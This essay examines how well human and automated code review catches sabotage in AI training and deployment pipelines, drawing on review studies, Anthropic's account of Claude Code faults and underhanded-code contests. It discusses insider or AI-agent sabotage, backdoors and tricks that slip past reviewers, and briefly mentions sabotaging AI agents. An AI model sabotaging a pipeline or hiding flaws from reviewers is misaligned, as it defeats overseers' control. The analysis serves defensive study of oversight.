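# Can reviewers catch sabotage in large changes to AI training and deployment systems?

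## What is a reviewer asked to check when an AI pipeline changes?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a computer system before it takes effect. Software companies use it mainly to catch mistakes and to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. AI laboratories inherited the practice from software engineering. Their engineers constantly change the pipeline, the chain of programs, data and settings that produces a trained model and puts it into service.

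Nearly everyone who changes an AI pipeline wants to improve it, but an insider (a person or AI agent with legitimate access) might want to damage it. Review is one of the few points where a colleague could notice the sabotage. The chance of noticing depends partly on what the reviewer gets to see, which varies much more in an AI pipeline than in ordinary software.

### One change, from author to training run

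Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company trained its open AI model SmolLM3, includes a code change small enough to follow. The model was too big for one processor's memory, so the training program split it across two. The program started both halves from the same random numbers when each should have had its own, and the model learned less well than it should have. The fix removes one line of code and adds a few that give each processor its own "seed", the number from which a computer generates random numbers.

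At a company that reviews code the way Google says it does, an engineer making such a repair edits a private copy of the code and uploads the result to a review tool. The tool displays a diff, which lists the lines added, removed or altered relative to the current version. (On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, the diff and its description together make up a pull request.) Automatic checks run first and can reject the change before any colleague sees it. Then a reviewer, usually just one, reads the diff, comments on particular lines and waits for a revised version. Once satisfied, the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", and the engineer merges it, adding it to the shared code that everyone else builds on.

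At Google, that mark means that the code does what its author says and that another engineer can understand it. Google also requires approval from an owner of that part of the code and from someone versed in its style for the programming language, but the author may fill both roles. Reviewers defer to authors on approach and often approve a change, trusting the author to make final corrections without another review. The process relies on colleagues meaning well, and Google says it built the process around trust in its engineers.

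*Deploying Code*, a chapter by Google security engineers Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in the company's book on secure systems, instead describes review as a form of multi-party authorisation. This means that nobody can alter the system alone.

After a change is merged, automated systems build and deploy it. Spradlin and colleagues use "build" for any step that turns input files into output files, and "deployment" for assigning an output to the place where it will run. A training run fits their definition of a build because it turns code, data and settings into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The chapter recommends that each build also produce provenance, a signed record of its inputs, what it did with them and which system ran it. Without that record, carefully reviewing the source reveals little about the file that users receive.

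Unlike the product of an ordinary build, a trained model can't be read, so errors have to be found through measurements and may take a long time to appear. SmolLM3's training run used 384 processors for about a month. Hugging Face's engineers noticed the seed fault only after the model had trained on about a trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), when its test scores fell behind those of a smaller predecessor at the same stage. The loss curve, the standard gauge of training progress, had looked fine throughout. The engineers fixed the few lines and started the run again.

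### What the reviewer sees of code, data, prompts and settings

Review is best suited to changes like the training-code repair above, because the reviewer sees the exact lines and can in principle work out what the program will now do. But this takes knowledge that the diff doesn't supply. Nanotron, the training framework behind SmolLM3, has about 66,000 lines, and the better-known Megatron-LM has 269,000. The faulty seed line was correct for a model that fits on one processor, so a reviewer could spot the problem only by knowing that this model needed more than one.

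The diff for a change to the data mix (the choice of training datasets and the proportion of each) leaves out most of the substance. The settings file for Hugging Face's small trial runs lists three datasets by name, with weights of 0.7 for educational web pages, 0.2 for Python code and 0.1 for mathematics. Someone reviewing a change to the mix sees a different name or number. The full run used about 24 terabytes of data, and the model trained on 11 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 60,000 years to read that much text. The data also couldn't be stored in an ordinary code repository, since GitHub's *Repository limits* sets a maximum of 100 megabytes per file.

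Even the visible numbers are hard to judge by reading them. The SmolLM3 team followed published research and began with 25% code in the training mixture. Scores on English tests dropped markedly, and the team settled on 10%. The programs that prepare the data can also have bugs. One bug deleted every system message from a set of training conversations, and the engineers discovered it by chatting with the resulting model.

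Specifications and system prompts are written in ordinary language, so a reviewer can understand every word but may still not know how the text will affect the model. A specification is a written statement of how a model should behave, which a laboratory uses in training or instructing it. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's message. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's 2026 account of three faults in its coding assistant, includes an example. Engineers added two sentences to the system prompt to make the model less wordy, with a limit of 25 words between actions and 100 in most final answers. Weeks of internal testing found no harm, and the company released the change on April 16. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to measure each one's effect, and one test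 showed a 3% drop in performance. The company had removed the two sentences by April 20.

Settings are values that control how programs run, and a change to one can be as short as one word. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort, roughly how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. The company had tested the change and explained it to users, but they found the product less intelligent. It reversed the change on April 7.

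Settings also tend to get less scrutiny than code. Google requires review for almost every code change but allows some configuration changes without it. Spradlin and colleagues remark that engineers who would never release a program built from a private copy may readily deploy a changed setting that nobody else has seen. This seems backwards for AI systems, where a one-word edit can alter every answer a model gives.

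### Why honest diffs get long

Google advises keeping changes to about 200 lines, and about 35% of its changes touch a single file. Many harmless changes are much larger. Other programs generate some files, such as a search index, and a small edit to the source can change thousands of lines in them. A formatting tool that re-indents a file makes every line count as changed without changing what the program does.

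When a project upgrades a dependency, an outside library that it relies on, the diff may show only a new version number and none of the library's new code. If the project keeps its own copies of its libraries, the diff also includes the library's changes, which can add a large amount of other people's code to the review. Hugging Face warns its readers to test even a "seemingly innocent library upgrade", because such upgrades can introduce subtle bugs into a training run.

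Large companies also run tools that make the same edit across their entire codebase. One engineer at Google may have hundreds of these changes awaiting approval at once, and the company asks reviewers to raise only concerns about their own code because the process behind the edits has already been reviewed. AI-written code adds to reviewers' work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at one large software company were struggling with both the number and the size of pull requests. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports only negligible differences between agents' and people's pull requests in the number of files changed.

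So a reviewer can't treat length as a warning sign. Skimming the repetitive parts is a reasonable habit, and it is nearly always harmless.

### Defect, carelessness and sabotage

A harmful change may be an honest defect, made by an author who took ordinary care. It may be careless, meaning the author skipped a precaution that colleagues would expect, for instance by releasing a program built from a private copy with unreviewed edits. Or it may be sabotage, where the author intends the harm. *AI Integrity*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses "model sabotage" only for attacks that degrade what a model can do, and "model subversion" for attacks that train a model to serve the attacker's interests. Sabotage in the everyday sense covers both. One form of subversion is the backdoor, hidden behaviour that gives its author access or influence under chosen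 conditions.

These categories differ in what the author knew and wanted, which a diff doesn't record. The remaining fault in Anthropic's account shows the difficulty. On March 26 the company released a change that should have cleared the assistant's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it on every later turn, so the assistant kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, several layers of tests and use by the company's own staff. After the release, engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic describes this as a mistake, and there is no reason to doubt it. But reviewers would have had the same evidence if someone had written the same lines out of malice.

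The reviewers would also have had good reason to assume a mistake. Sabotage surely makes up a tiny share of all changes at any working company, so a reviewer who treats an odd line as a mistake will almost always be right. The reviewer usually leaves a comment and the author submits a corrected version, so a saboteur stopped this way may lose only that one attempt.

A reviewer can reject a bad change without knowing whether the harm was intended, and Spradlin and colleagues plan for well-meaning and malicious insiders together. Intent matters more for interpreting the evidence. Most research on code review concerns accidental flaws, whereas a saboteur can choose where to put the harm and disguise it. Catch rates for accidental flaws are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well review defends against sabotage. Spradlin and colleagues claim only that review makes an attack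 harder and more likely to be detected, and they say it gives no protection when insiders collude.

### What has to go right for a catch

Three things have to hold at once for review to catch a harmful change:

1. The harmful part is in what the reviewer sees.
2. The reviewer reads it attentively.
3. The reviewer recognises it as wrong.

Review misses a harmful change if any one of the three conditions fails. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, review would catch about 73% of harmful changes.

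What the reviewer sees depends partly on the tool. GitHub shows at most 300 files and 20,000 lines of a pull request's diff, and by default it hides files that the project has marked as generated. A newer version of the review page, which GitHub (2025) released as a preview, raises the limit to 1,000 files and shows very large changes one file at a time. Reviewers can get around these limits by downloading the whole change and reading it elsewhere. A bigger problem is material that was never in the diff, such as the documents in a dataset that the diff only names, the code in a library that it lists only by version number, or the contents of a release artefact, the packaged file that users install. Part of the 2024 backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, existed only in such a package. A second reviewer doesn't help here, because both reviewers see the same diff.

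A second reader may help because reviewers' attention is scarce. The median developer surveyed by Newman and colleagues spent six to ten hours a week on reviews, and their interviews link heavier review loads to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reading. Spradlin and colleagues warn that a reviewer who doesn't understand a change, and doesn't ask, is only rubber-stamping it.

Recognition can fail even when the other two conditions hold, as Braz, Fregnan and colleagues showed in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021). They gave 146 participants, most of them working developers, a change of about 140 lines that contained a security flaw and everything needed to spot it. After a first review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Sixty of the 146 still didn't find it. The participants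 were reading unfamiliar code for a study, and a team that knew its own code might well do better. But the flaw was of a common kind, and the researchers hadn't disguised it.

Developers surveyed in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) most often named a lack of security knowledge as the obstacle, and one pointed out that vulnerable code often doesn't look bad. Automated reviewers seem to have similar trouble. When Anthropic later ran its review tool on the change that had made its assistant forgetful, this time supplying the related code from other repositories, the newer of two models found the bug and the older one did not.

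## How much do human reviewers catch?

A catch rate is the share of flaws that reviewers find, so calculating it requires knowing how many flaws the code contains. Nobody knows that number at a working company. Experimenters therefore plant flaws or use code whose flaws they already know. In three such experiments, described below, catch rates ranged from about a third to three fifths. Company studies are more useful for estimating how much code one person can read properly, which matters here because honest changes to an AI pipeline are often very long.

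Only about 15% of reviewers' comments point to a possible defect, but this well-known statistic doesn't measure how many defects reviewers catch, because they also comment on many other things. Some people still take it as proof that review doesn't find bugs. The blog Entropic Thoughts compares the statistic with the fact that only about 15% of smokers get lung cancer, although smoking causes more than 80% of cases.

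### What the Cisco study measured

The usual advice on how much code to review at once comes from a 2006 study by Jason Cohen of Smart Bear, a company that sells review software. For ten months, 50 Cisco developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, an audio and video conferencing system, before adding it to the shared code. They used Smart Bear's tool, which logged the lines in each change, the hours spent on it and the defects they reported. The study covers 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

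In AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, Cohen judged reviews by defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per thousand lines. Density dropped sharply in changes of more than 200 lines. Cohen calls 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Density also dropped as reviewers read faster. Cohen considers 400 to 500 lines an hour the fastest sensible speed, and suspects anyone going faster than 1,000 isn't really looking at the code.

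Some of Cisco's reviews must have far exceeded these limits, because the study's totals give an average of 1,280 lines per review. A few very large changes could account for much of that average.

Cohen also recommends stopping after about an hour, but the argument for this is weak. It says that because reviewers should read at most 400 lines, at no more than 400 lines an hour, they should read for no more than an hour. But reading 400 lines at or below that speed takes at least an hour. At 300 lines an hour, a pace well within Cohen's advice, it takes 80 minutes. Oram and Wilson's *Making Software* (2010) has better evidence, in a chart based on work that Dunsmore published in 2000. The reviewers in that data found about one defect every ten minutes for roughly the first 60 minutes, and then the rate fell suddenly. Tiredness is the obvious explanation, though the easy defects may have run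 out.

*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post on the full Cisco chapter, adds details that make the results less clear-cut. Smart Bear didn't fully trust the defect records in its own tool, so its analysts read the discussions from 300 randomly chosen reviews. They counted as a defect any code edit that wouldn't have happened without the review, which is a generous definition. Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines, but 61% of the reviews found none. A review may find nothing because the code is clean or because the reviewer was inattentive, and the defect count doesn't show which. The blogger was also wary of the study because the tool's vendor ran it, and noted that it had no control group.

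### Length or hours?

The same chapter contains a result that seems to undercut the 200-line limit. Reviewers found defects at about the same hourly rate in large changes as in small ones. Cohen's rule of thumb is 15 an hour, and 94% of reviews came in under 20. (Calling this "constant" is a stretch when most of the sampled reviews found nothing at all. The data show a rough ceiling, and no clear trend with size.)

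If reviewers find defects at a steady hourly rate, Cohen's result about speed follows from arithmetic alone. Defect density is the number of defects found per hour divided by the number of lines read per hour. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour has a defect density of 37.5 per thousand lines when reading 400 lines an hour, but only 15 per thousand when reading 1,000. Small changes also distort the measure. One defect in a 20-line change counts as 50 per thousand lines, so a very small change scores either zero or well above average.

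So reviewers' abilities probably don't drop sharply at 200 lines. But even if they find defects at a steady hourly rate, they are less likely to find one particular flaw in a larger change unless they spend more time on it. Suppose, for illustration, that code contains 30 defects per thousand lines and that a reviewer finds 15 in an hour and then stops. The reviewer would find all the defects in a 500-line change, but only one in eight of the 120 defects in a 4,000-line change. The objection to Cohen mostly affects the remedy. If the number of defects found depends on the hours spent, splitting a large change into pieces helps only if it gets someone to spend more hours reviewing it.

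Older data from Lucent, a telecommunications company, also suggest that the hours spent on a review matter more than the length of the material. *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) analysed 340 reviews at a Lucent development centre in Nuremberg, including 101 reviews of code. The process was much more involved than reviewing a pull request. Several people, most often three, prepared separately and then met to log the defects. The median code review took eight person-hours, and the median piece of code had 1,450 lines.

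The researchers estimated how strongly preparation time and size were each related to the number of defects found, holding the other constant. They expressed both in standard deviations to make them comparable. For code reviews, the estimate was 0.56 for preparation time and a statistically insignificant 0.13 for size. Extra preparation brought diminishing returns, which the researchers suggest is because reviewers get tired, they are under deadline pressure, and the remaining defects are harder to find.

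These are correlations, and they may arise partly because reviewers spend longer on code when they keep finding problems in it. Still, the Lucent results are hard to reconcile with the idea that length alone makes review ineffective.

Neither study followed the software after its release. *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the way a team reviews code explains how many defects turn up after release. It repeated an earlier analysis of Qt, a widely used software toolkit, and applied the same method to Google's Chrome browser. The measures included the number of reviewers, the length of the discussion and the number of rushed reviews (faster than 200 lines an hour).

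The apparent effect of review changed from one release to the next and depended heavily on which variables the model included. Models that left review out fitted the data at least as well. Past defects were among the strongest predictors, and they explained some of the apparent effect of review, because changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with a history of defects.

Chrome requires a review for every change, so the comparison was only between more and less thorough reviewing, and the result doesn't show that review is useless. But it leaves little support for the idea that a team can count on fewer defects if it keeps to a particular reading speed.

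A more recent figure on size has an even weaker basis. The online guide *Modern Code Review* states that reviewers find 66% to 75% of all defects in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines, and attributes this to a study of 212,687 pull requests. That study, *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* (2025) by Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues, used language models to score the quality of pull requests from 82 open-source projects against six engineering skills. Its abstract gives the same number of pull requests but contains nothing about defects by size. Even a sound figure of this kind would be hard to interpret, because the share of defects in a size band depends on how many changes fall into it.

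### An experiment on splitting changes

Engineers often recommend splitting a long or muddled change into several simpler ones. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues tested this advice on 28 professional developers and graduate students. Participants first learned the code of a small arcade game by adding three features to it. They then reviewed a change of about 100 lines across seven files, in which the researchers had planted three faults. Half saw one pull request that mixed a new feature with a reorganisation of existing code, and the other half saw the same work as two pull requests.

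Splitting the change into two pull requests made no detectable difference to the number of faults found. Participants given a single pull request found 20 of a possible 42 (14 people, three faults each), and those given two found 17, a gap that chance could easily explain. Splitting did reduce false alarms, from six to one. Participants with the split version also suggested more improvements to the code, 19 against seven, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

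The study also doesn't test Cohen's limit, because 100 lines is well below it. Together, the reviewers made 37 of 84 possible catches, or 44%. That rate is more worrying because the change was short, and the reviewers knew something about the program and had clear instructions to look for functional errors. They also typically took 13 or 14 minutes, which is close to Cohen's recommended speed.

### Ten hours for one change

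Most changes are short enough that reading time is not a problem. According to *Modern Code Review*, the median change at Google is 24 lines. Reading time becomes a problem with bulk changes, which AI laboratories make, like other software companies.

A change of 4,000 lines takes ten hours to read at 400 lines an hour, so a reviewer who stops after each hour needs about ten sittings. Ten hours is at least a week's reviewing time for the median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues. At Lucent's pace, which was very roughly 180 lines per person-hour including meetings, the change would take about 22 person-hours. The reviewer also has to remember code from earlier sittings, because a flaw may depend on two pieces of code that are far apart.

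If the reviewer instead spends one careful hour on the change and then approves it, they will have read 400 lines, a tenth of the total. The chance of a catch would be 10% if the harmful lines were equally likely to be anywhere and the reviewer always recognised them on sight. With the 44% recognition rate from the arcade-game experiment, it would be about 4%. A reviewer who knows the system should do better by going straight to the parts where a fault would do most damage, and a quick skim of the rest would catch some things. Splitting the change into ten pull requests of 400 lines would not reduce the total reading time. It might not speed up approval either, since *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) reports that smaller pull requests took no less time to be accepted or merged.

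Real reviewers don't seem to increase their scrutiny in proportion to the length of a change. *Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development* (2018) covers 8,329 reviews from one company project with 201 members. Longer changes took longer to get through review, but reviewers tended to exchange fewer messages about them.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, found a similar pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. The odds that a given file received any comment fell by about 8.7% for each additional file in the pull request. If that rate holds from two files to 20, a file's odds of receiving a comment in a 20-file pull request are about a fifth of what they are in a two-file pull request. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, because a reviewer may read a file closely and have nothing to say about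 it.

The order of the files matters too. Most review tools list them alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In an earlier experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, 106 participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. Rahman and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their own data, where 56.7% of files in first position later appeared in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth.

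However, their way of identifying bugs is crude. They counted a file as faulty if the next pull request to change it did so in an edit whose description contained a word such as "fix" or "error". More than half of all the files they examined counted as faulty. The share was lowest, at 35%, in pull requests with ten files, and exceeded 60% in those with two or three. The researchers suggest that very small changes may give a reviewer too little context, but I would not base a policy on that dip.

 

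A more practical idea from Rahman and colleagues is for review tools to show how much attention each file has received. An approver could then see which parts of a long change nobody had looked at.

### Why reviewers overlook flaws they have read

More time helps only if the reviewer recognises the flaw when they reach it. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013). They hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and the average developer found between two and three. More experienced developers weren't reliably better.

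Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. This suggests that they differed in how readily they reported a suspected flaw, as well as in how much they understood. A company that wants its reviewers to catch more should therefore expect to spend more time on false alarms.

Adding reviewers should help if different people miss different things. If each reviewer has a chance p of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of k reviewers finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the standard formula given by Laitenberger and colleagues. With a 40% chance each, two reviewers catch the flaw 64% of the time and three catch it 78% of the time. If the flaw is harder to find and each reviewer has only a 5% chance, three reviewers catch it 14% of the time.

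The formula also assumes that reviewers' misses are independent. This is probably too optimistic, because a line that looks right to one competent engineer is likely to look right to another. And most companies don't assign three reviewers to a change. *Modern Code Review* reports that more than 75% of changes at Google have a single reviewer.

Telling reviewers what to look for can make a large difference. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, many participants who had missed the vulnerability found it after being warned that one was present, which brought the share who found it to 59%. Participants also did better when the code made a possible attack easy to see. However, the warning was a stronger hint than reviewers get in ordinary work, where nobody can tell them that a flaw is definitely there.

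A follow-up experiment, *Less Is More* (2022), used a more realistic prompt. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 participants to review a change that contained a vulnerability, and asked some of them to pay particular attention to security. The researchers estimated that this request alone made participants eight times as likely to detect the vulnerability. Some participants also received a security checklist, but it did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the change and its flaws.

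If a one-line request helps so much and a list of specific hints adds so little, many reviewers must already know enough to spot the flaw but not be looking for it. Developers themselves complain of a lack of security knowledge, but that may be true of different people. The warning in the 2021 experiment helped reviewers who could recognise the flaw once they looked for it. Those who still missed it may have lacked the knowledge, the patience or both.

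Asking reviewers to think about security takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but there are two reasons not to expect an eightfold gain. Participants in the experiment saw the request only once, and reviewers may soon ignore a reminder that appears on every change. The word "security" also makes engineers think of familiar weaknesses, such as a web form that accepts dangerous input. It may not prompt them to question a random seed in a training program or a dataset's weight in the training mix, either of which a saboteur could use to do harm.

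### When almost nothing is malicious

Reviewers in experiments see flaws far more often than reviewers at work see sabotage. Google's developers submit more than 20,000 changes every working day. If one change a year were malicious, that would be about one in five million, and most engineers would never see a malicious change in their careers.

*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested whether people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered pictures, somewhat as airport staff look for weapons in baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

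Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

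There is some dispute about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers take back an answer they had just given, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Many of the misses in their experiment were apparently slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" key. But Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that the effect persisted in a further series of experiments, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). They concluded that people could still tell targets from clutter just as well when targets were rare, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. Several of their attempts to shift people's standards failed, so reminders and incentives may not be enough to fix this. A brief spell of practice with frequent targets and immediate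 feedback did work.

The percentages shouldn't be applied to code review. A volunteer searching a picture knows what the target looks like and decides within seconds, while a code reviewer has to work out what a program will do and may not know what form the harm would take. Code reviewers also find ordinary defects often enough to stay in practice, which helps them catch sabotage that looks like an honest mistake.

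The shift in standards seems more likely to carry over from radiology to code review. Someone who has never seen a malicious change would need unusually strong evidence before suspecting one. The results on security prompts fit the idea that reviewers' standards of evidence depend on what they think they might find. This remains an inference because those experiments changed the instructions, not the number of flawed changes. A direct test would have the same engineers review two long series of changes, one with many flaws and one with very few. That would be slow and expensive, which may be why the comparison comes from radiology rather than software.

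The practice-and-feedback result suggests that a laboratory could try occasionally sending reviewers a harmless test change with a known flaw, blocking the change from reaching any real system, and promptly telling them whether they caught the flaw. The laboratory would also learn how often its own staff catch flaws in its own code, which it can't learn from the published studies.

### Evidence from honest authors

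Nearly all the research on human review concerns flaws that nobody was trying to hide. Exceptions include underhanded-code contests and a 2026 experiment in which developers worked with sabotaging AI agents. The Cisco and Lucent developers were looking for their colleagues' mistakes. Experimenters who planted flaws wanted a fair test, so they chose flaws that a capable reviewer could find from the material provided, which a saboteur has no reason to do.

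Honest defects are also plentiful. Removing half of them before release helps a team a lot, and tests and users will expose many of the rest. Catching half is a much poorer result when a single flaw matters and its author has already considered how the tests work. Honest defects also take up the reviewer's time. If a reviewer finds at most about 15 problems an hour, a change with many small mistakes can fill the whole session with legitimate comments.

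Cohen's results on author preparation show how much can depend on the author's good faith. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer through the change, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those reviews. Cohen considered whether writing the notes might have led authors to find and fix their own mistakes, or whether the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. After reading 300 of these reviews, Cohen settled on the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and raised questions about other parts of the code. The blogger who examined the chapter found the second more believable and wanted to know how often reviewers had caught a defect in a line that the author had annotated, but AgileConnection's summary doesn't include that figure. Cohen may well be right about Cisco, where authors had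 every reason to correct the mistakes they noticed, but an author who had added a flaw on purpose would leave it in.

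## What did contests in innocent-looking malicious code show?

Underhanded code looks correct to a reader but does something harmful. Programmers have competed to write it in public contests since 2004, and their entries are a rare collection of flaws designed to get past a reviewer. The contests showed that such a flaw fits easily into a very short program and that experts can miss it even when they know something is wrong. They didn't measure how often a working team would miss one. A later analysis of the first contest suggests that simple automatic checks would have stopped most of its entries.

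### The contests and their rules

Daniel Horn announced the Obfuscated V Contest in October 2004, shortly before the US presidential election. In *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest*, Horn (2004) wrote that the electronic-voting scandals of the time had partly inspired the contest. Each entrant wrote a short program, in C or a related language, that appeared to count votes for Bush, Kerry and Nader correctly but favoured one of them.

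The rules in Horn's *The Obfuscated V contest* (2004) set up one category for programs that could miscount on any day and another for programs that had to count correctly until election day, November 2, and then miscount. The organisers would run the second group on November 1 to confirm that the counts were correct. The next day, judges would read all the programs and run the one in each category that looked most correct, which would win if it miscounted.

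Scott Craver, who teaches information security at Binghamton University, entered Horn's contest and then founded the Underhanded C Contest, which ran from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2015. In that contest's *FAQ*, Craver recalls being impressed that a program that only counts characters could pass its tests by failing only on one chosen day. The contest's *About* page describes yearly tasks that included miscounting votes, shaving money from transactions and leaking information. Entrants had to make their code as clear and readable as they could, and they earned extra points if the flaw, once found, would look like an honest mistake.

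Craver wanted to learn which tactics work and what makes them possible. Craver told people who suspected an attack on open-source software that the contest shows "we need more code review, not less".

Two later contests applied the idea to cryptography and blockchain programs. The Underhanded Crypto Contest began in 2014 and asked for encryption designs with hidden weaknesses. Caudill (2015) hoped, in *On the Underhanded Crypto Contest*, that these designs would teach reviewers to detect such weaknesses. The Underhanded Solidity Contest, held in 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024, covers Solidity, a language for programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain.

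### A warhead detector in 66 lines

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest was based on a problem in nuclear arms control and was sponsored by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction. In the problem, two imaginary countries have agreed to destroy warheads, and each wants proof that the other isn't destroying fakes. An inspector could scan a warhead for the radiation pattern of plutonium, but the scan would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. So the countries agree on a program that compares the scan with a reference pattern and outputs only whether they match.

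Entrants wrote the code that makes the comparison. It had to work properly in general but accept a fake under conditions the inspected country could arrange. Entrants put their explanations in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without help.

The contest drew more than 40 entries. About a third used the same trick, according to *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016). The trick exploits calculations with undefined results, such as zero divided by zero. Most of these entries didn't reach the shortlist, partly because C programmers are wary of any division without a check for zero, so they tended to notice the trick.

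Linus Åkesson won with a program that has 66 lines of source code, according to his *Faking Fissile Material* (2016). One of the program's files stored each measurement as an eight-byte number, and another read the same data as four-byte numbers. The misread values were still usable because of how computers store whole numbers in the eight-byte format. But the error made the program compare only the first half of the scan, and it shrank large differences within that half to small ones. A fake with a little fissile material could pass if something else in it gave off enough energy in the half that the program did not compare.

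The judges liked that a country could exploit the flaw without touching the computer. The program also used a standard method for comparing scans, and a reader who missed the mismatch would find nothing else odd in it. NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* adds that no standards existed for writing or reviewing code for this kind of inspection.

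A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, normally processes one file at a time, and each of Åkesson's files was consistent on its own. A tool that compares definitions across files should expose the mismatch. A ban on redefining names from the language's standard library should too, since Åkesson's program did that. Someone who knew radiation measurement could also find the fault without reading the code, by altering only the second half of a scan and noticing that the comparison gave the same result.

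### Wheeler's forty programs

The fullest study of such code is *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Wheeler searched the published entries to the 2004 voting contest, including two of Wheeler's own, for the exact lines that did the harm.

This was difficult even with the organisers' short published explanations of each program's trick. For four entries, the explanation was wrong, misleading or incomplete. One attributed the wrong count to a swap of the letter O and a zero, which was present but wasn't the main cause. Another was so loosely worded that it seemed to refer to something the program didn't contain. The third program's trick was in a build command that the organisers had left out, so the published source file was harmless. Wheeler thinks that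 anyone who saw the command would have been suspicious at once. The fourth program contained no attack, so Wheeler excluded it, leaving 40.

Of these, 25 relied on five recurring kinds of trick:

- Nine misused macros, shorthand names that the compiler replaces with other text.
- Seven relied on characters that look alike, such as the letter l and the digit 1.
- Five read or wrote outside the memory set aside for a piece of data.
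- Two hid working code in what looked like a comment, a note to human readers that the compiler ignores.
- Two confused the symbol for setting a value with the one for comparing values, as did someone who tried to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel in 2003.

Honest programmers make many of the same mistakes, and tools already exist to catch them. Wheeler picked five simple checks and worked out which programs each would catch. The totals below come from Wheeler's results for each program, and some programs count under more than one check.

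| Check | Programs caught, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Compiler warnings, with many optional ones switched on | 15 |
| Strict limits on macros | 9 |
| A ban on names that look like digits | 8 |
| A tool that watches the running program for memory errors | 5 |
| Editors that colour code and comments differently, plus forced reformatting | 2 |

Together the checks caught 30 of the 40 programs. They should have caught 31, but a compiler bug suppressed a warning about misleading indentation. Wheeler thought that six of the other nine would look suspicious to a reader, for instance because they contained needless repetition. Only three were neither caught nor suspicious. One prepared only part of a table of data, another treated data as the wrong type, and the third tested the same condition twice instead of two different ones. Wheeler suggests further automatic warnings that could detect each of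 them.

Wheeler judged that 25 of the 40 programs would not look suspicious to a reader, and the checks caught 21 of them. Those 21 included the winners of both categories, each of which set off a relevant compiler warning. The three programs that escaped had middling or low scores in the contest, so a high score from human judges seems to be a poor guide to whether a program will get past a tool.

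Ordinary testing would also have helped. The three programs that escaped detection, and the one missed because of the compiler bug, all came from the category that miscounts on any day, and Wheeler notes that good tests could expose every program in that category. If Wheeler's judgements are right, the five checks, an alert reader and a decent set of tests would together have caught all 40.

### Checks chosen with hindsight

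Wheeler chose the five checks after studying the programs. He acknowledges that some people might call this unfair, but replies that the analysis only needed to show that a few simple, general checks can often detect underhanded code.

The 75% figure is good evidence that such code can be countered, but it isn't a forecast of what the checks would catch next time. A ban on digit-like names is bound to look effective on a sample in which eight programs used them. A forecast would require choosing the checks in advance and then testing them on entries from another contest.

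Wheeler ran only the compiler on the programs and judged the other four checks by reasoning about what they would do, so half of the 30 catches rest on judgement. The compiler's 15 catches are firmer evidence because its warnings were designed to catch common programming mistakes, not this contest's entries. But Wheeler used a much newer version of the compiler than the 2004 entrants could have tested against.

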